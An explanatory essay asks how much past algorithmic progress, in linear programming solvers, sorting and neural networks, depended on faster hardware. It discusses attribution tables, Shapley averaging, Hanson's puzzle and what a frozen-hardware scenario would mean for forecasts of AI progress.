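# How much algorithmic progress depended on faster hardware, and what that implies for AI

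## Algorithms, hardware and the frozen-hardware question

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list, finding the shortest route between two towns or fitting a neural network to data. Algorithmic progress means getting better performance from the same amount of computing, or the same performance from less. Both algorithms and hardware have improved enormously since the 1940s, and people who compare the two often find gains of similar size. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) examined logic solvers, game programs, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning, and estimated that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

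That comparison doesn't show whether algorithmic progress depended on faster hardware. Programmers might have found the same methods on the computers of 1970, or they might have needed each new generation of machines to test their ideas, to run them at all, or to reach problems big enough for the ideas to matter. The difference has little practical importance while hardware keeps improving, but it matters a great deal if hardware stops improving.

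### Running time and problem size

Computer scientists describe an algorithm's speed by its running time, the number of elementary steps it takes as a function of the size of the problem, usually written n. For sorting, n is the length of the list. They most often study the worst-case running time, which is the most steps the algorithm takes on any input of size n.

A running time has a growth rate and a constant factor. The growth rate describes how quickly the number of steps increases with the problem size, n. If an algorithm takes n² steps, doubling n quadruples the work. Some growth rates make large problems impractical to solve. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares exponential growth to guessing the combination of a lock, where each extra ten-digit dial multiplies the number of possible combinations by ten. Trying every combination is tedious with four dials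 and impractical with fifty. The constant factor is the overhead on each step, which multiplies the running time by the same amount whatever the problem size.

How much a better algorithm helps depends on the problem sizes that the hardware can handle. In sorting, for example, a simple method compares every item with every other and needs about n² steps for a list of n items. A better method repeatedly splits the list in half and merges the sorted pieces, which takes about n log₂ n steps, where log₂ n is the number of halvings that bring n down to 1. For 1,000 items, the simple method needs about 1,000,000 steps and the better one about 10,000, a gain of about 100 times. For 1,000,000 items, the simple method needs about a trillion steps and the better one about 20 million, so the gain rises to about 50,000 times with no change to either method.

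A large constant factor can make the merging method worth using only on faster hardware. Suppose it needs so much bookkeeping that each of its steps takes as long as 200 steps of the simple method. It is then half as fast at 1,000 items, equally fast at about 2,200 (the crossover size), and 250 times faster at a million. If a machine can perform a million simple steps in the longest time its owner will wait, it can sort 1,000 items with the simple method but only about 550 with the merging method, so the owner has no reason to use the merging method. On a machine a million times faster, the same wait is long enough to sort a million items with the simple method and about 180 million with the merging method.

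In real problems too, the gain from better algorithms can depend on problem size, so an improvement factor means little unless the size is given. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) gives the example of solving the Poisson equation, which physicists use for gravitational and electric fields, on a cube divided into small cells. Twenty-four doublings of hardware performance give a speedup of about 16 million. Over an equivalent period, better algorithms gave a larger speedup on grids finer than 64 cells to a side, and their advantage grows without limit as the grid gets finer. Not every problem saw such gains. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reports that around half of the 113 algorithm problems surveyed improved very little.

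### How hardware grew

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes Moore's law as the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. More transistors do not by themselves make a computer faster, but for some decades speed rose along with the number of transistors. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) explains why. Robert Dennard and colleagues showed in 1974 that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches 1.4 times faster, and the energy of each switch falls to little more than a third. The heat per unit of area stays the same. Helped by this and by better chip designs, the performance of a single processor grew by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years, a more than 600-fold increase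 overall.

Then the growth slowed sharply. Designers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size, and chips reached about 130 watts, the limit of what air can cool. Slides by the National Research Council (2011) date the slowdown to 2004. Manufacturers turned to chips with several processors working in parallel. These chips finish work sooner only if it can be split into pieces, and splitting it doesn't reduce the total number of steps.

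Neural network computations can be divided among many machines, and AI has grown largely by adding machines. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI estimates that the rate was roughly sixfold in 2023. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. "Hardware growth" can thus mean faster processors, cheaper calculations or more machines, and these have not changed at the same rate.

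### Compute and its measures

AI researchers use "compute" to mean the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the FLOP used to train one model. Research compute is the FLOP researchers use on experiments to find better methods, including experiments that fail.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory that triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times as much effective compute. Researchers measure a single advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs three times as much, the gain is 3. The gain may be the same at every scale, or it may grow with compute, as the gain from merging grows with the length of the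 list. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats advances whose gains grow with compute as the likely source of most past progress in training language models.

### The question stated

Suppose computers had stopped getting faster, cheaper and more numerous on a given date, but the same researchers had kept working. Which of the algorithmic advances made since then would still have happened, and how much would they have been worth?

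In the strict version of the frozen-hardware question, the speed of each chip, its price and the total quantity of chips all stay fixed. In a weaker version, only speed is fixed and buyers can still get more chips for their money, which is close to what happened to single processors after 2004. If the price also stops falling, the total quantity can still rise if someone spends more. Even when the total is fixed, one laboratory can still collect a larger share of it for a single training run.

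Freezing total hardware capacity also leaves the existing machines running, so the number of operations they have performed keeps growing while capacity stays fixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates the total operations used to develop an innovation from the hardware capacity used, measured in operations per second. A freeze would delay experiments that need many operations, but it may prevent those that need a bigger machine than anyone owns.

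A limit on the largest training runs differs from a strict hardware freeze, and people who argue about "stopping compute" do not always mean the same thing. In the comments under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a ban on runs beyond the current size would at most about double the time to advanced AI, because researchers find better algorithms through many small runs. Another answered that compute causes algorithmic progress, so progress would stagnate if compute did. The first replied that compute would still get cheaper for everyone under the ban. The two claims are compatible, because cheap small experiments could sustain progress under the ban, while progress could still stagnate under the strict freeze.

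The date of a hardware freeze matters because it determines how powerful the machines remain. Forethought cites an estimate that language-model training became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 with training runs growing as they did, but only 155 times more efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. It adds that the rate would be different at another constant level. How long the freeze has lasted matters too. Progress might look almost normal in the first years, because researchers would still be working out what to do with the machines they had.

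"The same researchers" means that their number, skill and hours change over time as they actually did. This assumption is artificial, because growing hardware attracts people and money. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) think it plausible that a slowdown in compute would come with a slowdown in research labour. But the assumption separates the effect of hardware on research from its effect on recruitment.

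A frozen-hardware scenario should let researchers change what they work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that AI researchers developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. With frozen hardware, the same people would presumably have looked for methods that worked well at the scale they had, and found some that remain undiscovered. Counting only the advances that would have been lost therefore overstates the loss.

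Games consoles provide a small example of progress on fixed hardware. The blog post *What would happen if computers never got any faster* (2020) describes how programmers got the three-dimensional shooter *Wolfenstein 3D* running on a console meant for cheap side-scrolling games. The console had not changed, but the tools, the mathematics and the designers' ingenuity had advanced. The example is only partial, because the computers used to write games kept improving.

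### Discovery, adoption and benefit

An advance can depend on hardware in being discovered, in being adopted, and in the size of its benefit.

An algorithmic advance depends on hardware for its discovery if researchers needed faster or more plentiful machines to find it, or to convince themselves that it worked. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, describes how better hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in a given time. Some methods need little experimentation. For example, a person can think of merge sort without a fast computer and count its steps with a pencil. It is much harder to work out on paper how well a new neural network design will train.

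Even after a better algorithm is discovered, people may not use it for years because its overhead is too large for their machines, as with the owner who could sort only 550 items by merging. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, gives two explanations for the similar pace of hardware and algorithms. The first is that better machines let people explore more ideas. The second is that as machines grow, users may be switching to algorithms they already knew but that have bigger overheads. If hardware were frozen, such algorithms would remain unused.

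The third dependence remains even if people would discover and adopt the algorithm without faster hardware. If hardware were frozen at the point where lists of 1,000 items are the practical limit, people might still find the merging method and, if its overhead is low, use it. But their gain would be a factor of 100 and would never reach 50,000. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case for AI. In the conventional model, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms raise capability without limit even if T never changes. In the alternative model, capability equals A × T only while A is smaller than T. With T fixed, capability rises to T² and stays there, however good the algorithms become.

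An advance can be discovered without large models even if its wide adoption and most of its benefit depend on them. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory that language models need for relating each word to the others. As Josephson (2025) recounts in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern and the advantage hardly showed, and it became important as models grew. Josephson calls such advances "compute-dependent" because they help only at scale, and concludes that the largest ones also needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That may well be true, but it takes separate evidence, because someone with a small machine could still have discovered a method that helps only on large ones.

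Many AI forecasters project compute and algorithms as separate trends, so in their forecasts a slowdown in compute leaves the algorithmic trend intact. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that research compute drives algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI systems can complete. Dependence on compute also matters for the prospect of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research rapidly find better algorithms without needing more chips. Josephson regards this as less likely if the most important advances show their benefits only with a large amount of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* points out that better algorithms weaken government restrictions on access to chips, but that these restrictions may also slow the search for better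 algorithms.

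## Why a share of past gains is not an answer about cause

People who compare algorithms with hardware usually divide a past gain in performance into a hardware share and an algorithm share. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, contains the best-known example. It came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert at the Zuse Institute in Berlin. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about one minute, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

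The two factors multiply, so the natural way to turn them into shares is to count doublings, which means taking logarithms. The hardware factor of 1,000 is about 10 doublings, and the algorithm factor of 43,000 is about 15.4. The algorithm share is therefore 15.4 out of 25.4 doublings, or about 61 percent, and the hardware share is the other 39 percent.

The council printed the figure under the heading "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", and others soon repeated the claim. The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes the computer scientist Edward Lazowska as saying that gains from algorithms make those of Moore's law "look trivial". But the 61 percent figure only compares two programs and two computers. It doesn't show what programmers would have written if computers had stopped improving after 1988.

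### The problem behind the figure

Grötschel's problem was a linear program. For example, a factory may have to decide how much of each product to make each week, with limits on labour, materials and storage. If the total cost and the use of each limited resource are sums of the quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number, finding the cheapest plan is a linear program, and the software that finds it is called a solver.

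Slides by Bixby (2015), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, almost certainly describe the same test. The production plan had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In 2002, the 1988 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, took 29.8 days to solve it on a Pentium 4 computer. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

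The 82-year figure looks like the measured time on the new computer, 29.8 days, multiplied by the estimated 1,000-fold gain in processor speed, which gives 81.6 years. Nobody ran the 82-year calculation, and the multiplication doesn't account for whether a 1988 computer had enough memory to hold the problem.

"Algorithm" also has a broad meaning here. Bixby identifies the method as the primal simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, so the 43,500-fold gain came from better ways of carrying out an old method.

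The figure also comes from a single problem, and a favourable one. Sherry and Thompson quote it in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* but object that linear solvers may not resemble other algorithms. Even among the five families of algorithms they plotted, the gains differed by orders of magnitude. Grace warns more generally that people tend to notice a problem because progress on it has been fast, and therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective comparisons.

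Even within one kind of problem, the algorithm share can vary widely from one example to another. Koch, Berthold and colleagues, in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, list nine mixed-integer problems, which are like linear programs except that some quantities must be whole numbers. Moving from old solvers on an old computer to new solvers on a new one gave a 33-fold speedup on one problem and a 43,725-fold speedup on another. They put the hardware gain at about 20-fold. If that holds for both problems, the algorithm share is about 14 percent for the first and 72 percent for the second.

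### Old and new programs on old and new computers

A complete attribution test runs the old and new programs on both the old and new computers, which gives four cells. Grötschel's figure fits into them as follows.

| | 1988 computer | 2003 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 program | 82 years (calculated) | 29.8 days (measured) |
| 2003 program | about 16 hours (calculated) | 59.1 seconds (measured) |

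Both calculated cells assume that the older computer would have been 1,000 times slower whichever program it ran, and the division into 1,000 and 43,000 follows from that assumption. A real test would measure the bottom left cell. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran tests of this kind in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, using modern logic solvers on twenty-year-old machines, and others have made similar comparisons with chess programs.

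In a popular thought experiment, Bixby asks which of the two mixed cells you would rather have, today's solver on a computer from 1991 or a 1991 solver on today's computer. For mixed-integer problems, the new solver on the old computer is about 400 times faster. In Grötschel's case it would be about 43 times faster, taking 16 hours instead of 29.8 days. The comparison shows which finished product, the new solver or the new computer, is worth more to a user who can have only one.

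The answer also depends on the task, and sometimes the old program can't do the task on any computer. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem for neural networks that recognise images. The gain from algorithms looks small if the target is an accuracy that early networks nearly reached, because extra compute brings them up to it. But an early network might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to match today's best accuracy, so by that measure nearly all the gain comes from algorithms.

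### How the order changes the shares

Suppose an old program takes 1,000 seconds on an old computer and 100 seconds on a new one. A new program uses large tables that don't fit in the old computer's memory, so it takes 500 seconds there. On the new computer, the tables fit and the program takes 10 seconds. The total gain is 100-fold.

If we change the computer first, the time falls from 1,000 to 100 seconds, and the new program then brings it down to 10. Hardware and software each contribute a factor of 10, so each gets half the credit. If we change the program first, the time falls only to 500 seconds, and the new computer then brings it down to 10. Software then contributes a factor of 2 and hardware a factor of 50, so software's share drops to 15 percent, although all four running times are the same.

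| Order of change | Hardware factor | Software factor | Software share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer first, then program | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Program first, then computer | 50 | 2 | 15% |
| Average of the two orders | 22.4 | 4.5 | 33% |

The disagreement arises because the program and the computer interact, so each contributes more when combined with the other. Grace suggests estimating software progress by subtracting hardware's contribution from total progress. If that contribution is what a faster computer does for an unchanged program, then subtracting it counts the whole interaction as software progress, as in the first row.

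Such interactions occur in real tests. Koch and colleagues point out that an old program doesn't automatically benefit from extra processor cores, because programmers must redesign the algorithm to use them. They also note that a 32-bit program can't use more than 4 gigabytes of memory. On their new computer, which had eight cores, an old program written for one core would leave seven idle. The extra cores help only once the new program is running, so a test that changes the computer first counts their benefit as algorithmic progress.

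Even the hardware factor depends on how busy the new machine is. Koch and colleagues measured it by running essentially unchanged code on 16 problems, on both an old machine and a new one. The average time fell from about 1,146 seconds to 56, which gave their factor of 20. When the new machine was fully loaded with other work, the average was 121 seconds, which would have given a factor of about 9.5.

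One fix is to average over the possible orders, as in the bottom row of the table. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. We calculate how much each cause adds when it arrives, for every possible order, and then take the mean for each cause. Two causes have two possible orders, and three have six. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses this method to divide gains in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms.

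The advantages of Shapley averaging are that the shares always add up to the whole gain and nobody has to choose an order. But the 33 percent figure depends on a convention for splitting the interaction, and a different rule would split it differently. A more serious problem for the frozen-hardware question is that the calculation assumes the new program would exist either way. "Program first" means running the finished new program on the old computer, not leaving researchers with old computers and seeing what they write.

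### The objection to reading these tests as evidence of cause

Writers easily slip into causal language when they describe attribution results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for instance, reviews such results across several fields and concludes that algorithmic advances are "a vital driver" of improved performance, on a par with hardware. A reader could easily infer that about half of progress would continue if hardware stopped improving.

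A reader attacked that step in 2023 on LessWrong. The post under discussion was by johnswentworth (2023), in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, and relied partly on an OpenAI study of image-recognition networks. Over about seven years, the compute needed to match the best network of 2012 had fallen about 44-fold. The reader replied that people routinely misinterpret such "time-travel" comparisons. The argument goes roughly like this:

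1. The test takes a finished program and runs it on two computers.
2. The only benefit of hardware that can show up is therefore that the finished program runs faster.
3. Researchers also used faster hardware to find the program in the first place.
4. Some of the gain that the test credits to algorithms would therefore not have happened without better hardware.

It follows, according to the reader, that hardware's measured share is only a loose lower bound on its causal role.

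The first two steps describe the test, and nobody has much reason to dispute them. The third must be true to some extent in almost any field where people experiment, though it matters much less for something like merge sort. Fichte and colleagues concede that advances in hardware and algorithms "cannot be separated entirely", since programmers exploit new chip features and chip designers adapt chips to suit programs.

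The reader also made a much stronger claim, that most of the clever innovations would not have happened if the price of computing had stayed constant. In the reader's view, researchers short of compute would have spent their time on hand-tuned tricks with no lasting value and skipped much of the trial and error that published papers leave out. The evidence for any good idea would have come from experiments too small to convince anyone. The reader added a thought experiment about researchers stuck with the graphics cards of 2011. All of this is plausible for neural networks, but it concerns the size of the effect, which the flaw in the four-cell test can't settle. The test could not detect the effect whether faster hardware had produced 5 percent of the algorithmic gain or 95 percent.

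The four cells behind Grötschel's figure are consistent with a wide range of effects from freezing hardware. If programmers would have found all the improvements on 1988 computers, freezing hardware would have eliminated 39 percent of the gain, counted in doublings, and left a 43,000-fold speedup. If they would have found none of them, it would have eliminated the whole gain.

*The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes the speedup of two commercial mixed-integer solvers over about thirty years as "independent of the hardware speedup". This is correct as a description of the measurement, which compares versions of the software and excludes gains from faster machines. The largest jump, almost tenfold, came in 1998, when programmers added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers while keeping all the whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had worked out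 a cutting-plane method in 1957, according to Bixby's timeline. The measured jump would be the same whether cutting planes weren't worth using on slower machines or programmers could have added them decades earlier and nobody had tried hard enough.

### What attribution can still predict

The same reader granted that these comparisons are useful for forecasting. Predicting when a fixed capability will become cheap requires the combined rate at which hardware and algorithms improve, and as long as both trends continue it doesn't matter which caused which. In Grötschel's example the time to solve the problem halved about every seven months. A company that couldn't afford to solve such a problem in 1995 could have used that rate to estimate when it would be able to.

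This use has limits too, because a trend can stop. The algorithmic part of Grötschel's figure amounts to roughly one doubling a year. That rate would have produced a further gain of about 2,500-fold from 2004 to 2015, but Bixby reported in his slides that linear programming algorithms made little progress after 2004. Koch and colleagues found a gain of only about ninefold between 2001 and 2020, though this is an average over many problems.

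Single-processor speed also began growing more slowly around 2004, but the shared date is only weak evidence that hardware held back linear programming. Mixed-integer solvers kept improving, and Bixby reports a 38.6-fold gain for one of them from 2009 to 2015. Linear programming may have been a more mature field, with fewer improvements left to find.

### What researchers would have done instead

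If hardware had stopped improving, researchers could have worked on different things and made up some of the lost progress. This biases hardware's measured share toward overstating how much progress depended on hardware, which weakens the claim that the share is a lower bound.

In the invented example, the new program takes 500 seconds on the old computer. Its designers had plenty of memory and designed the program to use it. If they had only had the old computer, they might have spent those years on a program that needed little memory, and reached 200 seconds. The freeze would then have reduced the total gain from 100-fold to 5-fold, a loss of 65 percent measured in doublings. Hardware's share of the gain was 85 percent when the program was changed first and 67 percent under the Shapley average, so both figures would have overstated the loss from the freeze. If the researchers had instead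 found no faster program, the loss would have been 100 percent and both figures would have understated it.

Hand-tuned tricks would also keep their value under a permanent freeze, so their gains could accumulate. When hardware is improving quickly, a trick that makes a program three times faster on one kind of machine has little lasting value, because a much faster machine may arrive two years later. The reader may still be right that these tricks would add up to less than the methods they displaced, but their poor record during decades of rapid hardware growth is weak evidence for that.

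Neural networks raise the same difficulty. Techniques for training large models often do worse than older ones at small scale, so testing current techniques with little compute will tend to make progress look more dependent on hardware than it had to be.

Answering the frozen-hardware question by experiment would require a fifth cell, in which the old computer runs the program researchers would have written for it if no better computer had appeared. That program is not available, so its likely speed has to be estimated from the history of particular algorithms, including when people first had the idea for each one, what experiments they needed and what kept others from using it sooner.

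## How faster hardware can produce better algorithms

### Hanson's puzzle

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates when people develop them so differently. Computing had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, a far faster improvement than in most other useful things, and the growth rate for algorithms seemed to be within a factor of two of the rate for hardware. Yet huge companies design and manufacture chips with a great deal of coordination and do most of the research in-house, while algorithms come mostly from small groups who watch and copy one another.

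A twofold difference in growth rates can produce a much larger difference in total gains. In one of Hanson's examples, simulating many bodies that attract one another by gravity, hardware made the simulation about 10⁷ times faster over thirty years, and software made it about 10¹⁰ times faster. Software's total gain was 1,000 times larger, but its growth rate was only about 1.4 times as high, because software gained ten factors of ten while hardware gained seven.

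Hanson favoured the explanation that better hardware leads to better algorithms. He thought people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but can't explore most of them on the machines they own. As machines improve, people try more ideas, and some beat the best existing method. He later added that people might already know better algorithms with too much overhead for small machines. He also considered three other explanations. Hardware and algorithms are both digital, which makes formal reasoning easier, but plenty of other digital technologies have grown much more slowly. Engineers in both fields use software, so better software tools might speed up both, but engineers in neither field give such tools much of the credit. New algorithms might make each generation of chips possible, but that didn't fit the accounts he had heard.

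If Hanson is right, governments should subsidise hardware research ahead of algorithm research, because better algorithms will follow anyway, though a little later. A shared cause outside computing, such as economic growth or how fast researchers communicate, could also explain why hardware and algorithms improve together, but many other technologies share those causes and have not improved nearly as fast.

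The match in rates may partly reflect which problems people choose to measure. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected exact algorithms for 113 textbook problems. Algorithms for the median problem improved by 6 percent a year on inputs of a thousand items and by 28 percent on inputs of a billion. The median overtook hardware only at about a trillion items. Algorithms in general don't keep pace with hardware, though the fastest 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Hanson's puzzle is about a narrower group, mainly solvers, game programs and simulations. AI may belong to this group too, since the Alignment Forum post *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites two estimates that put software's share of AI progress at about 50 percent.

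### How the effect could work

Hanson's favoured explanation is that faster hardware lets programmers run more experiments. Suppose a programmer faces ten yes-or-no design choices that interact, so that the only way to find the best combination is to test all 1,024. If each test takes an hour, the search takes 43 days, and the programmer might never start it. On a machine 100 times faster, the search takes about ten hours and could run overnight.

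But more experiments bring diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Running a hundred times as many experiments therefore increases the best idea's lead over the average by only about half. Real research is less random, and one success often suggests the next experiment. Even so, this mechanism gives no reason to expect algorithms to improve at the same rate as hardware.

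Larger problems can more directly cause algorithms and hardware to improve at matching rates. Suppose an old algorithm takes n² steps and a new one takes n. A machine that performs C steps in the time available can solve a problem of size C with the new algorithm. The old algorithm would need C² steps for that problem, so the compute-equivalent gain is C. If the machine becomes 1,000 times faster, the gain also becomes 1,000 times larger, even though neither algorithm has changed.

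More generally, if the running time falls from nᵃ to nᵇ, the gain is C raised to the power (a/b − 1). The gain grows at half the rate of hardware when the running time falls from n³ to n², and at twice the rate when it falls from n³ to n. Many ordinary improvements therefore fall within Hanson's factor of two, as long as people use faster machines to solve bigger problems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) similarly attributes most of the efficiency gains in language models from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose value grew with compute.

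Hanson's later idea about overhead is a special case, in which the new algorithm is slower on problems below a crossover size and so doesn't help until machines can handle larger ones. Textbook algorithms give it little support. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts, including constant factors, for 65 percent of their problems. Including the constants barely changed the gains, so better algorithms did not usually come with more overhead. Matrix multiplication is an exception. The 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm and its successors have such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation. They also warn that the algorithms they couldn't measure may be the more complicated ones.

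Faster machines don't always make an algorithm with high overhead practical. The ellipsoid method solves linear programs by enclosing the best solution in a shrinking ellipsoid. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. The simplex method can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, yet it remained in everyday use. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reports that no implementation of the ellipsoid method has ever performed satisfactorily.

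Interior-point methods, which move through the middle of the set of possible solutions, were more successful. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, trace the early ideas to the 1960s. People rarely used them then, partly because large problems were hard to compute and partly because rounding errors built up. Narendra Karmarkar revived the approach in 1984 with a version that ran in polynomial time and could compete with the simplex method. Faster computers probably helped, but the revival also needed a new mathematical idea.

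Faster hardware also speeds up testing and tuning. Changing one rule in a solver may speed up some problems and slow down others, so developers need to test the change on a large collection of problems to tell whether it helps. Lu and Yang, for example, used 383 instances from a standard library to compare processors. If each instance took an hour, running all of them would take 16 days on one machine. With the 20-fold hardware speedup that Koch and colleagues measured between 2001 and 2020, it would take 19 hours. Developers would then have time to look for improvements of a few percent, which add up over the years.

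Faster hardware can also lead to better algorithms by making more productive programming tools practical. A high-level language might make a program run ten times slower but let a researcher write it in a day instead of a week. That tradeoff is well worth making if the program takes a minute to run, but not if it already takes a month. The software explanation that Hanson rejected therefore still has a role, though a smaller one.

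Finally, a field that starts to produce useful results attracts people and money. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists recent entrants to the solver market, including Cardinal Operations in 2019, Alibaba in 2020, Huawei in 2021 and Lenovo in 2022, and reports that some of their solvers already rank among the best. Customer demand alone could have attracted these companies, so their arrival doesn't prove that faster hardware did. Faster hardware more plausibly drew people and money to machine learning, because so many of that field's successes needed powerful chips.

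Faster hardware can lead to better algorithms by attracting more researchers. Many people joined machine learning because of results that faster chips made possible, so if hardware had stopped improving in 2005, fewer people would have been working on better algorithms. A scenario that freezes hardware in 2005 but lets the number of researchers grow as it actually did therefore understates how much progress a real freeze would have prevented.

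### Three sources of algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* starts from the same observation that algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates. It suggests three places algorithmic progress might come from: theoretical insights that people can adopt quickly, insights that they can adopt only after hardware has grown enough, and experiments that need a lot of compute. Only the last two would explain why algorithms keep pace with hardware, because in both cases hardware limits how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI concludes that compute is probably the most important factor, but calls this speculative and recommends accepting it only tentatively.

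One advance can belong to more than one of these sources, so matching rates of algorithmic and hardware progress don't show that researchers needed compute to make the discovery. In the example above, someone could have found the n-step algorithm with pencil and paper, and its measured gain would still have grown exactly as fast as hardware. The matching rates may only show that people used faster machines to solve bigger problems.

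### The hardware lottery

Neural networks are the best-known example of an idea that succeeded only once suitable hardware was available. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. The standard training method, backpropagation, works backwards from the network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963 and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns all over an image, appeared in 1982, and researchers combined them with backpropagation in 1989. Most of the field still took about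 three decades to accept deep networks, those with many layers, as a promising direction.

Hooker attributes much of the delay to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in most computers. A CPU is good at long sequences of varied instructions, but data must pass between the processor and its memory through a single channel. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which a machine can split into thousands of small calculations and do at once. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks needed parallel hardware. Some teams built special machines, but most of those that worked were better suited to logic programming, and chips for neural networks cost too much to keep improving without a mass market.

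Video games provided the mass market for graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain many small processors that work at once. In the 2000s researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

For backpropagation and convolutional networks, the delay was in adoption. People discovered both using the computers of their time, and the repeated reinvention of backpropagation suggests that the idea was not especially hard to come up with. The hard part was convincing others that it was worth pursuing.

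But some discoveries also came late. Hooker writes that the number of layers turned out to be the key to better image recognition. Researchers could hardly have established this before they could train networks with many layers. They also needed to see where earlier attempts failed to develop methods for training very deep networks.

The date of the freeze would therefore have mattered a lot. With 1990 machines, researchers could have kept refining small networks but would probably not have learned how well large ones worked. By 2005 many households owned GPUs, but few people had tried training neural networks on them. A freeze then would have left much to discover with existing chips, although the networks would have stayed much smaller than today's.

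Neural-network researchers lacked suitable software as well as hardware. Before Matlab offered a neural-network toolbox in 1992, they had no obvious language for the work, and many wrote their programs in low-level languages. Better-suited tools such as Torch appeared only in the 2000s. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks are a famous example partly because they eventually succeeded, and it is much harder to count the ideas that still lack suitable hardware.

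Newer hardware can also discourage work on some algorithms. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, use operations that run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. If hardware had stopped improving before those chips became common, researchers might have put more effort into such designs. No one knows whether the results would have been as good as the methods that became standard.

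### Hanson's predictions

By 2013, improvement in serial hardware, which performs one step after another, had slowed sharply, while parallel hardware was still improving quickly. Hanson predicted that progress in serial algorithms would slow too, while parallel algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. He also expected progress in algorithms to slow by a comparable amount once parallel hardware slowed. The number of AI chips is still growing quickly, so that last prediction hasn't been tested yet.

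Linear programming supports his argument fairly well. Progress in the field slowed after about 2004, and the main methods were largely serial. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the set of possible solutions, and each move depends on the last. Interior-point methods repeatedly solve large systems of equations, which computers can do only partly in parallel. Lu and Yang argue that CPUs profoundly shaped both methods.

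GPUs have since made a different approach attractive, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which improves a rough solution through many steps that each take little computation. *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025) traces the method to a 2011 paper. Most of the computation is multiplying tables of numbers by lists of numbers, and Lu and Yang find that a GPU's advantage on this operation grows with the size of the problem. Researchers then improved the method itself, for example by restarting it at well-chosen moments. GPU versions became competitive with commercial solvers on some large problems, and *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a further improvement.

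*Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (2026) notes that users typically stop the faster method at a much less accurate solution than the older methods give, so a comparison of running times may not compare solutions of equal accuracy. The basic method also predates Hanson's prediction, so parallel hardware seems to have encouraged people to adopt and refine a known method more than it helped them discover a new one.

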